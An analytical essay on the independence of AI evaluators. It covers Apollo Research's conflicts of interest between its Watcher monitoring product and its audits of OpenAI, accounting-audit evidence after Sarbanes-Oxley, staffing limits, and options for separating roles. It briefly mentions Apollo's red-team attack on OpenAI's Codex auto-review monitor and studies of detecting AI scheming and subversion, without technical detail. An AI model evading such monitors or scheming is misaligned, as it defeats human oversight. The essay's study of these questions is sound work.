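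Apollo Research has combined different kinds of work for years. By 2024 it had a contract to develop deception tests for the British institute, had attacked OpenAI's fine-tuning service to find its weaknesses before release, and did some consulting for AI companies. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a newer combination of research and product work in Apollo's monitoring team. Researchers build monitors, customers use them on real work, and Apollo learns from the failures and publishes what might help AI companies improve their own monitoring. Apollo has also become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, to further its mission, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*.

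The explanation is plausible, since real customers' agents will fail in ways that no laboratory task covers. But the product gives Apollo two opposing conflicts of interest. Apollo has a reason to be gentle with OpenAI, because OpenAI could make it harder for Watcher to work with Codex. It also has a reason to be harsh, because a report that OpenAI's own monitoring misses things would help sell Watcher. These biases are unlikely to cancel out exactly, and readers can't tell which is stronger.

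Apollo may also end up checking its own work. In *From Research to Product*, Apollo Research describes a September 2026 pilot in which it attacked Codex auto-review, one of OpenAI's monitoring systems. It is now helping OpenAI fix the vulnerabilities it found. The team inside OpenAI will examine whether the company could detect reasoning related to subversion, and if that covers the repaired system, Apollo will be judging repairs it worked on. The team will also examine whether training encourages subversion. Apollo Research says the pilot builds on joint research with OpenAI, which included testing OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming. That experience makes Apollo unusually well qualified to study the question, but it also gives Apollo a stake in the answer.

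OpenAI faces a risk too. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it gives Apollo access to its monitoring systems and to behaviour those systems have flagged. Watcher's engineers would find those details very useful.

Apollo Research describes some of its safeguards in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price, and considers this right until the field has better arrangements. It refuses any payment that depends on the result and takes no other grants or investments from those companies. Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of its evaluation. Apollo tries to show sensitive information to as few people as practical.

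These rules cover fees and shares but not Apollo's product, Watcher. If OpenAI bought a large Watcher subscription, that would be neither a grant nor an investment. An employee who gained from Watcher's sales would have a financial interest in Apollo, not in OpenAI, so they could stay on the evaluation. Apollo has published only some details of its policy, and the full version may cover these cases.

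It would be hard to build a barrier in a company this small. Apollo lists its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, under monitoring and product as well as leadership, so at least one person is responsible for both sides. Apollo could still appoint someone with no product role to approve the evaluators' findings, keep Watcher's engineers from seeing OpenAI's information, and disclose whether any company it assesses is a Watcher customer. Apollo publicly complained in December about OpenAI's limits on access, which is some evidence that having a product has not made it reluctant to criticise its host.

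The other assessors at OpenAI have milder versions of the problem. Goodfire will use its own platform for the work, and Transluce makes a product called Docent for analysing how AI agents behave. Accenture's conflict is larger than any of these, because it sells help with the models it evaluates.

Telling readers about a conflict of interest is a weak remedy in cases like this. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had volunteers advise other people on the value of a jar of coins, and paid some advisers more if the other person guessed too high. These advisers exaggerated more when the other person knew about the payment, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Valuing a jar of coins is very different from auditing an AI system, but the result is a good reason to remove conflicts where possible.

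### What happened when accountants had to stop consulting

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act stopped auditors from selling certain services to the public companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems and running internal audits. Auditors can still sell these companies tax advice if the client's audit committee approves, and they can sell consulting to everyone else.

Researchers have looked for an improvement in audits and found a mixed picture:

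- Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not, using fees from 1995 to 2000. They found no significant link between corrections and fees for designing information systems or for internal audit, both of which Congress had since banned. There was a link with unspecified other services. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections.
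- Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) considered what auditors could hope to sell in future. Before the law, they found signs of weaker audits at some clients that went on to buy more services the next year. They did not find this pattern afterwards.
- Lennox (2016) studied later restrictions that the PCAOB placed on tax services. Companies bought much less tax advice from their auditors, but the quality of their audits did not measurably improve.
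- Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer (2021) found lower audit quality in offices that put more emphasis on other services. They attributed this to distraction.

The tax restrictions come closest to testing separation by itself, and they had no visible benefit. The result even suggests that an auditor can learn something useful from other work for a client. The 2002 ban looks more successful, but the same law created the PCAOB and its inspections, so nobody can say how much the ban contributed.

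These studies measure averages across thousands of audits. They could easily miss an effect that matters in only a few cases, and Enron was one case. They also depend on companies eventually correcting their accounts, which gives researchers a record of bad audits that AI doesn't have yet. The evidence gives little reason to expect that a ban on consulting would noticeably improve the typical AI audit.

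A narrow ban still makes sense because it would cost little. An auditor could not sell products to the handful of developers it assesses, but it could sell them to other companies, such as a bank that runs coding agents. Accenture would have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and keeping its much larger business with the company. Apollo would lose few potential customers, but it would still depend on Codex and Claude Code, and a growing product could still distract its managers.

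### The case for separation

Shlegeris's argument from skills holds if people who are good at running tests are often poor at judging a developer's overall case, and if the benefits of specialising outweigh what is lost when one team hands its results to another. METR's review of Anthropic's February report counts against the argument, because METR needed its own evaluations as well as the company's evidence to reach its verdict.

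The rule that nobody should grade their own methods works only if someone else is able to grade them. If only one group understands a test, an outside auditor can't tell whether the test works. The argument for separating the jobs is therefore much stronger for time horizons, which several outsiders have reanalysed, than for a new way of searching a training run for signs of scheming.

Independent graders can criticise developers freely because they don't need developers to give them access, but they still need evidence. That freedom is less useful if developers redact most of the important information or stop answering surveys. Separating the jobs therefore protects scorecards only if other people keep getting information out of the companies.

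Getting comparable results depends more on using a common method than on giving the job to a separate organisation. METR also does audits, but its own tests give comparable scores because it runs them in much the same way on every model. A specialised scorecard publisher that let each developer choose its own test settings would give worse comparisons.

Leicht would also separate evaluators from the groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations. Many evaluators and campaigners share funders, so opponents can say that the campaigners are creating work for their friends. His example is Dan Hendrycks, who was involved in drafting SB 1047, a failed California safety bill, and was also involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost some political support because of it.

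The problem persists. Apollo Research argues that outside assessments of training runs should become a standard part of AI safety and says it intends to conduct them. METR also wants the whole industry to adopt the kind of assessments it performs. Both may be right, and they know more about the subject than almost anyone, so a rule excluding them from the debate would leave lawmakers worse informed.

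Leicht proposes that evaluators become ordinary for-profit firms with less of a mission, hired by government institutes and civil society groups with no stake in the industry. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that such firms could do honest work if the companies they examined neither chose nor paid them. If developers hired them, however, evaluators without a sense of mission would lack one of the few things that now push them to be honest.

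### The case for combination

The shortage of experts matters only where two jobs need the same ones. People who can get the best performance out of a model are useful for both research and audits. Checking whether the responsible executive approved a release takes different skills, which an accounting firm could supply. Compiling public documents for a scorecard needs few technical specialists, and the Future of Life Institute borrows its expert reviewers part-time.

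Supporters of combined organisations also say much of the skill in evaluation is hard to write down. If so, two competent teams given the same model and written protocol should get clearly different results. An evaluator could test this cheaply by sending its protocol to another group and comparing the scores. A small difference would mean the groups could safely separate testing from auditing. Thurnherr and colleagues say the boundary between developing and conducting evaluations is sometimes blurred, which suggests the answer will vary from test to test.

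Researchers learn from audits what to work on next. Separate organisations could share those lessons if auditors were free to publish them, but at present they often aren't. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's November assessment, and outside the company only METR's researchers can build on that evidence. Heavy redaction strengthens the case for combining the jobs, but it also gives the few groups with access a growing advantage over everyone else.

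Handovers take time, which matters more for some tests than for others. If a handover takes six months, a coding test might be too easy for models by the end of it, but a check on whether staff respond to alarms would still be useful even after several years.

The weakest argument for combining the jobs is that separation blurs responsibility, because a test's author, the auditor who ran it and the publisher who reported it could blame one another for a bad result. Departments within one large organisation can have the same dispute, and outsiders would find it harder to see. A lead auditor who signs the overall conclusion solves most of the problem in either arrangement.

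### How many organisations the field can staff

The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo together have about 135 to 170 people, according to counts that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. If the "few hundred" full-time specialists worldwide means 300 and includes all of these people, the three organisations employ roughly half the field.

That leaves about 130 to 165 people for the American government's institute, SecureBio, Transluce, the universities and everyone else. Suppose a third of them went to work for new auditors. An auditor that covered biology, cybersecurity, misalignment and automated research might need five specialists in each, so that they could challenge one another's findings and replace a colleague with a conflict of interest. At 20 people per auditor, the group could staff two. If each auditor covered only one risk, it could staff eight or more.

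Dividing the field by subject therefore takes far fewer people than giving each job its own full-sized organisation. It also fits the proposal for a lead auditor who brings in specialists.

Work already under way uses a large share of the available staff. The six people Apollo has sent to OpenAI would be 30 to 40% of Apollo's January workforce. METR has six people at Anthropic and separate projects at OpenAI. Gyges considers METR understaffed even for checking Anthropic alone, and a rule that removed its researchers from audits would make the shortage worse. Anthropic was in early discussions with several more possible evaluators in October, including Hugging Face, so demand is still rising.

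The January figures are somewhat out of date. METR has raised a lot of money since then, and in May Apollo planned to expand its San Francisco office from three people to more than ten by the end of the year. If the field doubled, it could support several more auditors covering every risk. But recruits need training from the same experienced people the companies want as evaluators, so the number of independent organisations will probably grow more slowly than the number of staff.

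### Three ways to organise the field

The simplest design is *full separation*, in which each organisation does one job and no auditor sells anything else to a developer it audits. This would make conflicts of interest easiest for readers to understand. But there would be very few auditors to choose from, and each would depend on outside researchers to explain how the tests work.

*Combined organisations with internal barriers* would keep the experts together but give auditors separate managers and pay. Britain's accounting regulator took a similar approach in 2020, when it asked the four largest firms to run their audit practices separately from the rest of the business by June 2024, with independent oversight and with audit partners' profits tied to what the audit practice earns. Those firms have thousands of staff, and the barriers could be harder to maintain in an organisation of 20,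 where the auditor and the product manager may share an office.

A barrier also helps the public only if the protected team's judgement is published. At the rating agency Griffin and Tang studied, the more accurate internal team did little for investors, who relied on the published ratings. An AI auditor with a barrier should therefore let the protected team publish its own conclusion.

*Separation that grows as the field matures* would split the jobs at different times. Scorecards would stay separate from audits, and auditors would stop selling products or consulting to the developers they assess. Research and auditing could stay together until other teams could use the tests reliably, and outsiders would review the methods until then.

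| | Full separation | Combined, with internal barriers | Separation that grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Highest in principle, though a scarcity of auditors would make each one hard to replace | Weak in small organisations, better in large ones | Strong for grades and sales, weaker for test methods at first |
| Expertise | Splits small teams | Keeps teams together | Keeps teams together while skills are hard to pass on |
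| Speed | Slow, because each new test needs a handover | Fastest | Fast now, slower after the split |
| Cost | Highest, with duplicate staff and security | Lowest, apart from the barriers | In between, with outside reviews of methods |

The amount of work outside reviews require looks manageable. METR spent 28 person-weeks assessing research acceleration at Anthropic. A review of its methods would have added about six more if it took a fifth as much work as the assessment.

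Separating the jobs gradually suits the present field best. Before it was renamed in February 2025, UK AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for certification. That view is old by the standards of AI, but an auditor that only followed written instructions would still struggle to judge how much AI is speeding up a company's research.

The later split may never happen, because an organisation that does both jobs can always argue that its tests are not ready for others to use, and often only it will know whether that is true. A licensing body should therefore decide when to split the jobs, using conditions published in advance. It could require the split for a test once two outside teams had reproduced the results and at least three auditors could cover the risk it measures. Coding tests with automatic scoring might meet those conditions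 within a year or two, but judgements about scheming could take much longer.
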